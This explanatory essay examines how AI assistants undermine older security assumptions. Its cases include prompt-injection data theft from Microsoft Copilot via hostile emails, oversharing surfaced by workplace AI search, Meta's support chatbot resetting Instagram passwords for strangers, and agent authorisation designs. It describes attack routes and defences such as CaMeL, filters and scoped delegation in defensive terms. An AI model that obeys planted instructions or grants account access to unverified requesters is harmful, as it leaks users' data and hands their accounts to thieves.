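- Also in August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another data leak that Varonis had found and Microsoft had patched.

A list like this can make Copilot look worse than it is. Researchers study Copilot because so many companies use it, several of the firms involved sell protection against such attacks, and nobody publishes failed attempts. The number of disclosures is therefore weak evidence of how Copilot compares with its rivals. Still, ReLeak is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2025 repair restored the old property of email.

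### The lethal trifecta

The developer and writer Simon Willison has a short test for designs like this one, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in a post that shares Ravia's title, argues that data theft becomes possible whenever a system combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker may have written
- a way to send data out

Copilot had all three: it could read the employee's files, anyone could send it text by email, and its answers could make the employee's browser contact other servers. Removing any one of these would prevent this kind of theft. An assistant that reads strangers' mail but no private files has no private data to leak. One that reads only what trusted colleagues have written should receive no hostile instructions, and one that cannot contact the outside world cannot send private data to an attacker.

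The test is useful because it depends only on what the system can do, so a designer can apply it before anyone has found an attack and without estimating how often the model will obey planted text. Trail of Bits' rule for browser agents is based on similar reasoning.

Designers can easily get the last item wrong. Microsoft had tried to block Copilot's outgoing routes with the link filter and the list of trusted domains, so a reviewer in early 2025 might have concluded that Copilot passed. But anything that makes one computer contact another can be an outgoing route, including features that the assistant's designers did not build and may not have known about.

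A design can also pass the test and be unsafe, because the trifecta covers only data theft. The hidden text in Word documents changed a company's figures without sending anything out. An assistant with no outside connection could still repeat a stranger's false claim that a supplier has a new bank account, and an employee might then pay the wrong person.

### Filters that look for hostile text

The more common repair is a filter meant to recognise planted instructions before the model reads them, or to catch suspicious content in its answers. Filters are attractive because a company can add them to an existing product without removing any features.

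Classifiers that detect malicious instructions are hard to use on office email. Colleagues, customers and suppliers constantly ask employees to find, summarise and send things, so instructions meant for a model can look much like instructions meant for a person. Ravia describes detection as "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)" and adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks to train a classifier on.

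Ravia proposes a narrower target. An email from outside the company should not be able to make the model draw on the company's internal data without the user's consent, and he calls it an "LLM scope violation" when one does. He compares the term to "stack overflow", which named one type of memory error and helped engineers develop a specific defence against it. Aim sells a guardrail built on the idea. Willison sees no need for a new term, because he had seen similar attacks on a dozen products and traces them all to the same lack of separation between instructions and other text. If he is right, a detector for scope violations may catch more attacks than a general one, but its results will still be guesses based on the wording.

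Filters and similar defences can look very good in a fixed test. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) marked outside text so that the model could distinguish it from the user's request. The share of successful attacks fell from over 50% to below 2%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then tested twelve published defences, including spotlighting, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Wang and colleagues had a similar result on a smaller scale when they refined the planted text in their browser tests.

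### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

The other kind of repair lets the model read hostile text but limits what that text can cause. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send the latest price list to the customer named in yesterday's meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

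1. One model reads the employee's request, but not the notes, and writes a small program: open the notes, find the customer's address, find the price list, send it.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the notes and returns only the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks these records against a security policy. It can block the email or ask the employee to approve it.

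A sentence hidden in the notes cannot add a step that forwards the employee's other mail, because the program is written before any model reads the notes. The sentence might still trick the second model into returning an attacker's address. The records help here because they let the policy forbid sending a confidential file to an address that came from an untrusted document. The software enforces the policy no matter how persuasive the hidden sentence is. Hardy's capabilities, the tokens that would have protected Tymshare's billing file, work on a similar principle.

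On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss is modest, but the design handles some useful requests badly. If an employee says "do whatever the client asks in this email", the planning model cannot write the program without the email's contents.

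Separating the plan from the text would not have been enough to stop EchoLeak. When an employee asks a question, the plan to search, summarise and display the answer is harmless. The damage happens in the summary, when the model processes the hostile email together with confidential files. CaMeL's data tracking and security policies would also be needed, to record that the answer contains private data and to stop its display from contacting an outside server. A hostile email could still make the summary wrong, which CaMeL is not designed to prevent.

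### Can layers of filters be enough?

The old invariant held for every unopened message, whatever its contents. A filter blocks only a fraction of hostile messages, and an attacker can easily send more. If the filter misses a fraction *p* of them, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% miss rate, that chance is about 63% for 100 messages and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. A defender may notice the first failures and block the sender, but an attacker who finds one wording that works can send it to thousands of people. No improvement in the filter brings *p* to zero, so filtering cannot restore the invariant.

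Defenders of filtering can reply that email was never perfectly safe. Companies accept that spam filters miss some fraudulent messages, and they use several defences so that one failure is rarely a disaster. Three independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. Reddy and Gujral favour this layered approach and advise designers to assume that any single layer can fail.

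EchoLeak casts doubt on that calculation, because one email got through all the layers. Layers fail independently when the failures are accidental, but an attacker can study each layer and design one message to get past them all. The layers did make the attack harder. A specialist team needed about three months to get through, and no criminal is known to have done so first. Microsoft could also fix Copilot for every customer at once. That may be enough protection for an assistant that can reach only a little private data, but it is much less reassuring for one that can read an executive's entire mailbox.

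Layers also differ in what they depend on. Reddy and Gujral set out which measures should stop which parts of an EchoLeak-style attack. They expect strict limits on what the assistant's page may load to stop a zero-click leak, but not labels on outside text alone. They ran no experiments, but their reasoning fits the trifecta. A limit on outgoing connections works even if the hostile text goes unrecognised, provided the list of permitted destinations has no gaps like those in Microsoft's.

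They also suggest that assistants answer from internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options of this kind. This comes closest to restoring the invariant, because a person again decides when a stranger's message can have an effect. Outsiders' text can still get in through documents that employees save or copy. The restriction also makes the assistant less helpful. The employee who asked about the late delivery would get an answer without the supplier's explanation, unless they thought to ask for outside mail.

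## Workplace AI search and files nobody looked for

EchoLeak needed an email from a stranger, but a workplace assistant can expose confidential files without any attacker. Many companies let employees open documents that nobody meant them to read, such as a salary spreadsheet on a shared site or a draft list of redundancies. These overshared files caused little trouble because of an unstated assumption that employees would not find files they were never told about. *Copilot Security Assessment*, an undated sales flyer that Microsoft hosts, says the data stays safe only because employees "don't go poking around".

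### How permissions become too broad

Companies that use Microsoft 365 keep many shared documents in SharePoint, a system of internal sites. Each site has a list of the people and groups who may open it, and its folders and files normally inherit that list. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, blames most oversharing inside companies on settings rather than malice. A site's owner may have left it open to the whole organisation, or its sharing links may work for everyone by default. A folder may have stopped inheriting its site's permissions, so that more people can open the folder than the site. One built-in group covers the entire staff, although its name, "everyone except external users", sounds like a restriction.

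Access also builds up over time. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes employees who change jobs but still need their old files "for a while", and an IT department that moves on to the next request and forgets to remove the access. These mistakes go uncorrected because employees complain the same day if they have too little access but may never notice if they have too much. Varonis' *State of Data Security Report* (2025) counted more than 31,000 stale permissions in the average organisation.

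### An ordinary question about pay

Petri gives the example of a finance analyst who has permission to open a spreadsheet of bonuses but has never looked for it. The details might go like this:

1. A human resources manager saves the spreadsheet on a site that is open to all staff, and sends the link to three department heads.
2. For two years, nobody else opens it.
3. The analyst, who is preparing a budget, asks Copilot to summarise trends in compensation.
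4. Copilot searches the files that the analyst may open, finds the spreadsheet and passes it to the model.
5. The answer includes the bonuses of named colleagues.

The analyst asked a reasonable question and the permission check worked. The manager gets no warning, and may never find out if the analyst says nothing. The question doesn't have to be about the confidential subject. A team leader who asks which colleagues to book on a training course next spring could get an answer that draws on the draft redundancy list.

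### How much do companies overshare?

The published measurements come from companies that sell tools for finding or fixing overshared data. Besides Varonis, these companies include Concentric AI (*Data Risk Report*, 2025) and Cyera (*Announcing the Copilot Risk Report*, 2026).

| Vendor | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Varonis | 1,000 organisations in many industries and countries | 90% had sensitive files open to all employees through Copilot, and the average organisation had over 25,000 such folders |
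| Concentric AI | A selection of its own customers, January to June 2025 | 57% of records shared with a whole organisation contained sensitive information |
| Cyera | "Hundreds" of Microsoft 365 environments | A typical environment had over 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee |

The similar figures from Varonis and Cyera aren't directly comparable, because one counts folders and the other counts files, and a folder can hold thousands of files. Concentric AI's 57% is the share of widely shared records that are sensitive. It is easy to misread as the share of sensitive records that everyone can open, but it is little help in estimating that share.

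Concentric AI also left out values below 1,000, assuming those customers had already fixed the problem. This raises the averages. If four companies had 0, 500, 10,000 and 20,000 overshared records, the average would be 7,625, but leaving out the first two would make it 15,000. Concentric AI removed outliers too, which may have lowered the averages.

Concentric AI also reported that Copilot "accessed" almost three million sensitive records per customer, though customers averaged only a little over 3,000 interactions with it. That is nearly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, far more than any employee could have read in the answers. It is unclear what Concentric AI counted as access, but it probably did not mean that a person was shown the record.

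The press more often cites a different figure from the same company. Stone (2025) reports in *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* that 16% of business-critical data is overshared, with an average of 802,000 files at risk per organisation. Petri repeats the 16% figure, though Concentric AI's report on the first half of 2025 does not include it.

None of these vendors measured how often an assistant showed an employee something its owner wanted to keep private. Their figures are better evidence that oversharing is common than of exactly how common it is or how much harm it does. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has some reason to play the problem down, but it too treats oversharing as widespread enough to need dedicated tools.

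### Was obscurity a real protection?

Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they are already allowed to see. In their slides for administrators, *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Ke and Minasyan (2026) write that it "honors your existing permissions". If the analyst had lacked permission to open the bonus spreadsheet, Copilot would not have used it. Petri agrees and calls such disclosures a failure of data management rather than a bug.

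This is a fair description of the software, and it identifies who can correct the permissions. But a permission list can record only whether someone may open a file, and employees were permitted to open many confidential files that in practice they never would. The bonuses had stayed private for that reason, and Copilot ended that privacy without changing any permission.

Microsoft has acknowledged this elsewhere, writing in an account of its own preparations for AI that "security through obscurity doesn't cut it" when copilots can search a company's data so quickly (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI* repeats the point and calls obscurity "the old method", which is nearly an admission that companies had relied on it.

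US law recognised the same protection decades before AI assistants. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court considered journalists' request for the FBI's "rap sheet" on Charles Medico, whose family company allegedly had ties to organised crime and a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The journalists wanted only the information that was already on public record.

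Most of the events in a rap sheet were public because courts record arrests and convictions. But compiling them might have meant searching courthouses across the country, and 47 states restricted access to summaries of a person's criminal history. The Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold the rap sheet because a private citizen has an interest in its "practical obscurity," even when each item in it is public somewhere. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the Court argued in part that nobody would have needed a freedom of information request if the information had been freely available.

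A similar argument applies to the claim that Copilot reveals nothing new. If the analyst could easily have found the bonuses before, Copilot would have made no difference. The parallel is limited because the Court was interpreting a disclosure statute and did not address how companies should protect their files. The Court could also preserve the obscurity by letting the FBI withhold one existing compilation. An assistant makes a new compilation for every question, so there is no single file to withhold.

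Computers had weakened this kind of protection before. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* describes court documents kept in back rooms, which people could read only by visiting the courthouse and asking a clerk. The documents were already public, but putting them online gave far more people a practical way to read them.

Ordinary enterprise search, which covers a company's internal sites, had done much the same to office files. An employee who searched for "bonus" could have found the spreadsheet without any AI. Microsoft's own tools support this objection. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a setting that limits both company-wide search and Copilot to sites an administrator has chosen. Limiting company-wide search would make little sense if only Copilot could reach the other sites.

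So the invariant was already weak when Copilot arrived, but with search an employee still had to think of the word "bonus", notice the file in the results and choose to open it. Search therefore mainly exposed the files to people who were curious about them. An honest employee could stop at any of these points, and an employer could reasonably discipline one who went looking for colleagues' pay. Copilot does all three steps itself while answering a different question, so it can also expose the files to employees who weren't curious about them.

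### Permission reviews and labels

The most direct fix is to correct the permissions. Administrators can use SharePoint's tools to see how many people can open each site, counting each person once even if they belong to several groups, and to ask the site's owner to review who has access. Microsoft requires its own employees to confirm every six months that they still need each workspace they created and that it follows the rules. By default, only the owner and members can open a new workspace at Microsoft.

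Reviews depend on someone knowing what a site is for. Concentric AI found an average of more than four million records per organisation with no clear owner, which leaves reviewers with no owner to ask who should have access. Petri also points out that oversharing resumes as soon as employees create new folders and links, so one review is not enough.

If a site needs immediate protection, an administrator can use Restricted Access Control, which admits only people on a new list and overrides every older permission, including those on individual files and folders. It protects the contents from curious employees as well as from Copilot, but colleagues who need the site may lose access until someone adds them to the list.

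A sensitivity label marks a file as, for example, "confidential". The company can then encrypt files with that label, or set a policy that prevents Copilot from using them. Microsoft's IT department requires a label on every workspace and deletes any workspace without one. New files take their workspace's label by default, because most employees never change it.

Most companies are far from this. Varonis found labelled files in only one company in ten. Cyera reports that 97% of sensitive data had no label, and that about 40% of file types, including images and ZIP archives, cannot carry one. These figures also come from vendors and may not be exact, but a policy based on labels won't protect an unlabelled salary spreadsheet either way.

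A label policy may also apply to only one assistant. *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* describes a May 2026 test in which Microsoft asked Copilot and the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise SharePoint files. When a policy blocked Copilot from using a labelled but unencrypted file, the other three still read it. None of the four could read a file that the user had no permission to open. Microsoft published the comparison to promote Copilot over its rivals, so it may have chosen tests that favoured Copilot. These results are still what one would expect, because SharePoint checks permissions for every program that requests a file, while the policy was an instruction only to Copilot.

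### Restricted Content Discovery

Reviews and labelling can take months, so Microsoft also offers a quicker measure, Restricted Content Discovery. It lets an administrator hide a SharePoint site from company-wide search and Copilot without changing who may open its files. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes the feature's main purpose as preventing "accidental discovery" of high-risk sites while the customer corrects their permissions.

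The setting originally exempted files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared, so those files could still appear in the user's searches and Copilot answers. The user already knew about these files, but Copilot might still have used them in the wrong place. If the human resources manager asked for help with a message to all staff, Copilot could have drawn on the bonus spreadsheet that the manager had edited that morning.

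On 14 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove the exception later that month. Recently used files on restricted sites would no longer appear in Copilot or company-wide search, and SharePoint would stop showing Copilot buttons on those sites. The change would apply automatically to existing restrictions.

A forgotten site used to be hard to find because nobody mentioned it, and there was no record that its safety depended on this. Restricted Content Discovery replaces that obscurity with an explicit setting. Once an administrator restricts a site, the software keeps it out of everyone's search results. An audit log records when someone turns the restriction on or off, and if the company lets site owners manage the setting, they must give a reason for each change. Administrators can also list all restricted sites, so reviewers can check whether any site that should be restricted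 is missing.

The setting enforces a rule about finding files, so it does little once someone knows where a file is. Anyone with permission can still open it from a link or by browsing the site. Microsoft's documentation, which predates the July change, lists other limits:

- Searches made from within the site still work, and so do Microsoft 365's feed and recommendations.
- Administrators cannot apply the setting to OneDrive, where employees keep their individual files.
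- On a site with more than 500,000 items, the restriction may take over a week to reach search and Copilot.

A browser agent using an employee's login could also click through a restricted site's folders, because the employee's permissions are unchanged. Microsoft could restrict its own assistant further, but only narrower permissions would reliably stop an agent that opens pages the way the employee does.

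The restriction also protects only the sites an administrator selects. Administrators will probably think of the main human resources and legal sites, but may miss the old project site where a manager once saved a list of redundancies. Restricted SharePoint Search, the older tool, avoids this problem by hiding every site except those on an approved list, though employees can still find files they own or have opened before. But it also keeps Copilot from using helpful files on sites nobody has approved yet. Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites with the newer setting can also make Copilot's answers incomplete or inaccurate.

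## AI support agents, account recovery and login

Unlike Copilot, which answers employees who have already logged in, a support assistant for locked-out customers deals with people who cannot log in, and its job may include giving one of them control of an account.

On most websites, a user who forgets a password enters a username, and the site sends a link to the email address on file. Anyone who opens the link can choose a new password. The site accepts control of the mailbox as proof of account ownership, without checking who the person is, because the owner supplied the address earlier, usually when opening the account.

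A strong password does not protect an account from someone who can redirect the reset link. An outsider could do this by changing the address on file or by getting the site to send the link to a different one. Account recovery depends on the unstated assumption that only the owner can do either. This assumption holds easily on ordinary recovery pages, which generally take the address from the site's records and give the visitor nowhere to enter another.

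But some owners have lost the mailbox too, perhaps because it belonged to a former employer. If the site never makes exceptions, these owners lose their accounts permanently. If it does, it needs other evidence, such as an identity document, and somebody has to judge it. Instagram was slow at this. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog, Cybersecguru, which reported that recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. The delay was hard on owners, but it also slowed thieves down.

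### The Instagram takeovers

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, hoped to speed up account recovery with AI. It tested a support assistant on Facebook in December 2025 and released it more widely on 19 March 2026. In the launch announcement, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would carry out some requests itself, including password resets, and typically respond in under five seconds. At first, the assistant helped people who could not log in only in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

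According to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), outsiders may have used a bug in the recovery system to get into Instagram accounts between 17 April and 31 May. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that locked-out users could ask the support tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have refused to send the link to an address that had never belonged to the account, but it sent it anyway. A stranger could then set a new password and log in, and might also have got into the victim's Facebook or Threads account if it was connected.

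The takeovers coincided with attacks on well-known Instagram accounts, including those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the White House account and Bentivegna's. Meta confirmed the White House hack but not how it happened, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take over Instagram* (2026).

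Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, the day instructions began spreading on the messaging app Telegram. Engadget, citing the news site 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March. That is earlier than the first takeovers Meta reported, so either the early discussion did not immediately lead to takeovers or Meta's dates miss some cases. Victims' complaints might have alerted Meta sooner, but 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts* reports that people with stolen accounts found no way to reach a human.

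Meta's launch announcement described an AI system that had already prevented a takeover by noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. That system evidently did not stop these takeovers, and location may be part of the reason. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes using familiar devices and locations to recognise owners during recovery. Engadget suggests that the assistant relied on location, which an outsider can fake, when deciding whom to help.

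On the day it discovered the takeovers, Meta turned off the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then made all users whose accounts might have been affected prove their identity and choose new passwords. It promised to fix the address check before turning the tool back on, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

### How Meta counted 20,225 users

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the takeovers had potentially affected 20,225 people in total, as SecurityWeek reported. The letter to Nebraska, where the number was 37, sets out how the company counted. It included users who met three conditions:

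- someone had reset their password through the support tool
- they had not turned on two-factor authentication
- an unauthorised person had probably accessed their account

Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of these people may have been the rightful owners. For example, an owner who had lost access to her old mailbox could have used the tool in early May to add her new address and get back into her account. Her records would show an unfamiliar address, a password reset and a login, much as they would after a theft.

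This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot*, an early report of the Maine filing, gave the figure as "at least" 20,225, presenting an upper bound as a lower bound. However, the figure excludes users with two-factor authentication whose passwords the attackers reset, and anyone whose private messages the attackers could read in someone else's account.

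### What two-factor authentication stopped

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it protected accounts. Quartz (2026) reported that attackers could bypass it by asking the assistant to change the account's email address. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released a video of the method said it failed on accounts with two-factor authentication.

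Separating the password reset from the login that followed makes the reports easier to reconcile. Attackers could request a reset whether or not the account had two-factor authentication, so in that sense they bypassed it. But when they tried to log in to a protected account with the new password, Instagram asked for the second factor. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had targeted protected accounts with resets but had not taken them over. Meta said the same in its letter to Nebraska.

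Meta had a motive to play the damage down and the hackers had a motive to exaggerate it, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. The second proof worked because Instagram required it however the person had obtained the password, and because attackers apparently could not use the assistant to turn it off. A company might want its assistant to help owners who have lost their phones as well as those who have lost access to their mailboxes, but an assistant that could turn off the second proof could remove the protection that saved these accounts.

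### A missing check or a persuaded assistant?

Meta told Nebraska that the support tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to compare the address in the request with the one on file. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, offered a different explanation to Krebs on Security. He said that chatbots are as eager to help and as vulnerable to trickery as human support staff, whom fraudsters can talk into giving them access to an account.

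If Meta's explanation is right, ordinary code behind the assistant should have compared the two addresses. The model only had to understand the request and pass it on, and correct code would have refused a stranger's address whatever the stranger wrote. Engineers can add the missing comparison and test it. If Goldin's explanation is right, the model was supposed to judge whether it was talking to the account's owner, and the attackers convinced it that it was. Better training might make such mistakes rarer, but some would remain, as with the filters on Copilot's mail.

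The public evidence fits a missing check better than a tricked model. The reported requests were short and plain, and the accounts do not describe the assistant objecting to them. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection, because Meta had let a chatbot skip the entire recovery process. Meta also plans to fix the problem by changing the code rather than the model.

Meta has a reason to prefer this explanation, since it had promoted the assistant heavily and a coding error is less embarrassing than an assistant that is easy to trick. Outsiders confirmed the result but not the cause. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot to reset the password* reports that the news site TechCrunch verified the mailbox in the hackers' video had received a code.

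Meta and the reporters also describe slightly different failures. Meta writes that the system sent a reset link to an address with no connection to the account, while Krebs on Security reports that the assistant added the stranger's address to the account as part of the reset. Meta has promised to compare the address with those on file, but if the assistant can add an address first, the comparison will succeed and the log will show a correct check. The fix will therefore work only if nobody can change the addresses earlier in the same conversation.

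Either way, the system handled requests as if the requester's identity had already been verified. This gap can easily arise when different teams build the assistant and the recovery code, and each expects the other to check identity. Meta has not said whether that happened here. The failure did not require AI, since an ordinary web form that skipped the same comparison would have been just as open to thieves. But the assistant gave strangers a new route to a powerful function, with no employee involved who might have questioned the new address. The support system became a confused deputy, using Meta's authority over accounts on behalf of anyone who asked.

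An assistant would be safer if it had fewer decisions to make. Its reset function could accept only a username and take the email address from the account's records, so that a user could not supply a different address in the conversation. People who say they have lost access to their old mailbox would need a separate process, perhaps with a warning to the old address and a few days' delay so that the real owner could object. Account recovery would then lose much of the speed that Meta had advertised.

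### Regulators and courts

No regulator or court appears to have made a finding on the Instagram takeovers. The nearest official action is a Canadian investigation that arose from the opposite complaint, that owners could not get back into their accounts. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened it on 28 April 2026, eleven days after the takeovers began. Meta's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), published on 3 December, commits the company to, among other things, making the recovery process for hacked accounts easier to find. The Commissioner has suspended the investigation while Meta carries out its commitments, which it must do within six months. Under its terms, the letter is neither an admission by Meta nor a finding against it.

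In *Isgur v. Meta* (2026), a proposed class action from July, a Facebook user alleges breach of contract and wants her account back. Nothing shows that her case involved the Instagram tool, but both disputes put pressure on Meta to make recovery easier, which may also help thieves take over accounts.

### Agents inside a logged-in session

After a user logs in, a website usually gives the browser a cookie and accepts any request that comes with it for the rest of the session. The cookie doesn't show who is at the keyboard, so the site relies on an unstated assumption that the account holder is present and intends each action.

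There were always exceptions, such as a relative using an unlocked laptop or malicious software sending requests in the background. Banks therefore often ask for a fresh code before a customer pays someone new. Most sites rely on the session alone for less risky actions.

An agent can make the assumption false without anyone breaking into the account. Suppose a customer logs in to an insurer's website, asks her agent to renew her car insurance, and leaves her computer. The agent chooses a policy, ticks the box to accept the terms and pays. The insurer receives the same requests it would have received if she had done this herself.

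A ticked box used to be some evidence that a person had at least had the chance to read the terms, but now it may show only that the agent ticked it to reach the next page. The customer agreed to the task, but it is much less clear that she agreed to automatic renewal or to paying more herself after an accident.

An agent can also affect people who never agreed to its use. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) that people who write to someone whose agent reads private messages probably don't know about the agent. Its main concern was that companies might train models on those messages. Several companies that had planned to do so have now promised not to, but agents can still read the messages.

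The insurer's log would show that the customer accepted the terms at 12:40. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, uses the term "missing attribution" for the problem that services cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it. If the policy turns out to be the wrong one, the log would not show whether the customer changed her mind, the agent misread the page or an attacker's text misled the agent.

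This makes it harder to decide who should bear the loss. The insurer can argue that the order came from the customer's own session, and she can reply that she never chose that policy. The agent's developer might argue that she should have supervised it.

Older law may not settle who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a payment the customer did not want. A 1978 US law on electronic payments generally protects consumers from unauthorised transfers. But it excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A court might treat the agent like such a person and leave the customer with the loss. Or it might decide that an agent misled by a hostile web page had no authority to make that payment. Either way, the court would need to know what the customer had authorised, which the session does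 not record.

### Scoped delegation

One proposed fix, called scoped delegation, is to give the agent its own narrower permission instead of the user's session. Much of the technology already exists in OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one service act for a user at another. An OAuth token can identify both the user and the software acting for them, list the permitted actions, and expire on a set date. The insurance customer could let her agent collect quotes until Friday but not buy anything, and the insurer's log would record both the agent and the customer.

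In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, to AI agents. The service itself enforces the limits on the agent's access, so text on a web page cannot make the agent exceed them. The text can still mislead the agent within those limits, for example by making it leave out the cheapest quote. The service also has to offer delegated access. If the insurer does not, or if the customer finds it too much trouble, she can still let a browser agent use her ordinary session.

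Many tools for agents do not yet work this way. Ganesan cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A static key generally works for anyone who copies it, on any machine, until someone cancels it. OAuth tokens usually expire, but by default they also work for whoever holds them.

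### Agent Authenticator

Ganesan, an independent researcher, published the Agent Authenticator design in November 2026. It combines scoped delegation with keys that a thief cannot copy, an idea borrowed from passkeys.

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key often stays in secure hardware on the user's device, while the website stores the public one. The browser determines which site each key works for, so a fake bank site cannot obtain a login that works at the real bank. A passkey also requires a gesture from the user each time, such as a fingerprint scan. This helps show that a person is present, but it means an agent working alone cannot use a passkey.

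Agent Authenticator would replace most of these gestures with a mandate that the user signs in advance:

1. A program separate from the agent, the authenticator, creates a key in secure hardware. The key works for one agent at one service.
2. The user reads a plain-language mandate and signs it with a passkey. The mandate lists what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval, and when the permission ends.
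3. When the agent wants to act, the software that runs it identifies the service at the other end of the connection. The model has no say in this, so planted text cannot make it name the wrong one.
4. The authenticator checks the action against the mandate. If the action needs approval, the user receives a summary, for example on their phone, and approves that action alone.
5. The authenticator signs the request. The service makes its own checks and issues a short-lived token that only works with the agent's key.

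Each signed request shows whether the agent is acting within its mandate and, separately, whether a person approved this particular action. An ordinary session does not distinguish the two. The insurer could accept a quote request on the mandate alone but require a person's approval before a purchase.

The authenticator also records every request it signs or refuses, including the agent, the action and the person whose mandate applied. It links each record cryptographically to the one before, so an administrator could stop the recording but not hide the gap.

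Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of how much the system would slow agents down or how often users would approve something they should refuse. Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, and judges that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. In one of the three, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. Hardware-bound keys would have left no credentials on the disk to steal. That is plausible, but the same person designed the defence, chose the incidents and judged the results.

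Ganesan acknowledges limits to the design. A hostile instruction can still cause harm within the mandate. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, so an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the authenticator's check. Users may also tire of approval requests, as they may of SOPGuard's warnings.

Accounts with stronger credentials still need a recovery process. A user who loses the device that holds their passkey needs a way to register a new passkey. If a support assistant registers a stranger's passkey on the account, the stranger can sign mandates as the owner.

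### Voice recognition at banks

Some banks identify telephone customers by comparing their voices with a stored voiceprint. This assumes that nobody else can produce a close enough match, which was not always true even before AI could copy voices well. In 2017, a BBC reporter's twin brother got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using an AI-generated copy of his voice and his date of birth. Both reporters arranged the tests on their own accounts, so the tests show that imitation can work but not how often criminals succeed with it.

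Here the assumption failed because AI imitated the customer's voice, not because it acted as an intermediary. The bank's software compared two voices and correctly found them similar. Narrower permissions for agents would not help, because the caller appears to be the customer. The bank has to require proof that a copied voice cannot provide, such as confirmation in the bank's app on the customer's phone.

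## CAPTCHAs and agents that browse

Many websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening accounts, copying pages or submitting forms in bulk. A CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", gives visitors a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as typing distorted letters or picking out the pictures of buses. Sites that use these tests rely on software being unable to pass them.

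### The 2003 definition

The inventors of the CAPTCHA wrote their main assumption down. In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues tied the security of a test to an AI problem that nobody could yet solve. Suppose a computer draws a puzzle *x* at random, and *f*(*x*) is the right answer. A program *A* solves the problem if it answers within a time limit τ and is right often enough:

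Pr[*A*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)] ≥ δ

The problem underlying a CAPTCHA counts as hard if no current program can solve it and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. The designer then has to show that any program that passes the test could also be used to solve that problem. The inventors of CAPTCHAs saw a benefit even if one was broken, because that would mean AI had advanced.

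The guarantee therefore covered only the programs that existed at the time. A website owner who installed a CAPTCHA usually didn't see this limit. The owner copied some code from a supplier, whose server then reported whether each visitor had passed. The report had no expiry date, and nothing prompted the owner to ask whether the problem was still hard for programs. A forum might let new members post immediately because they had passed, and a shop might count each pass as a human customer.

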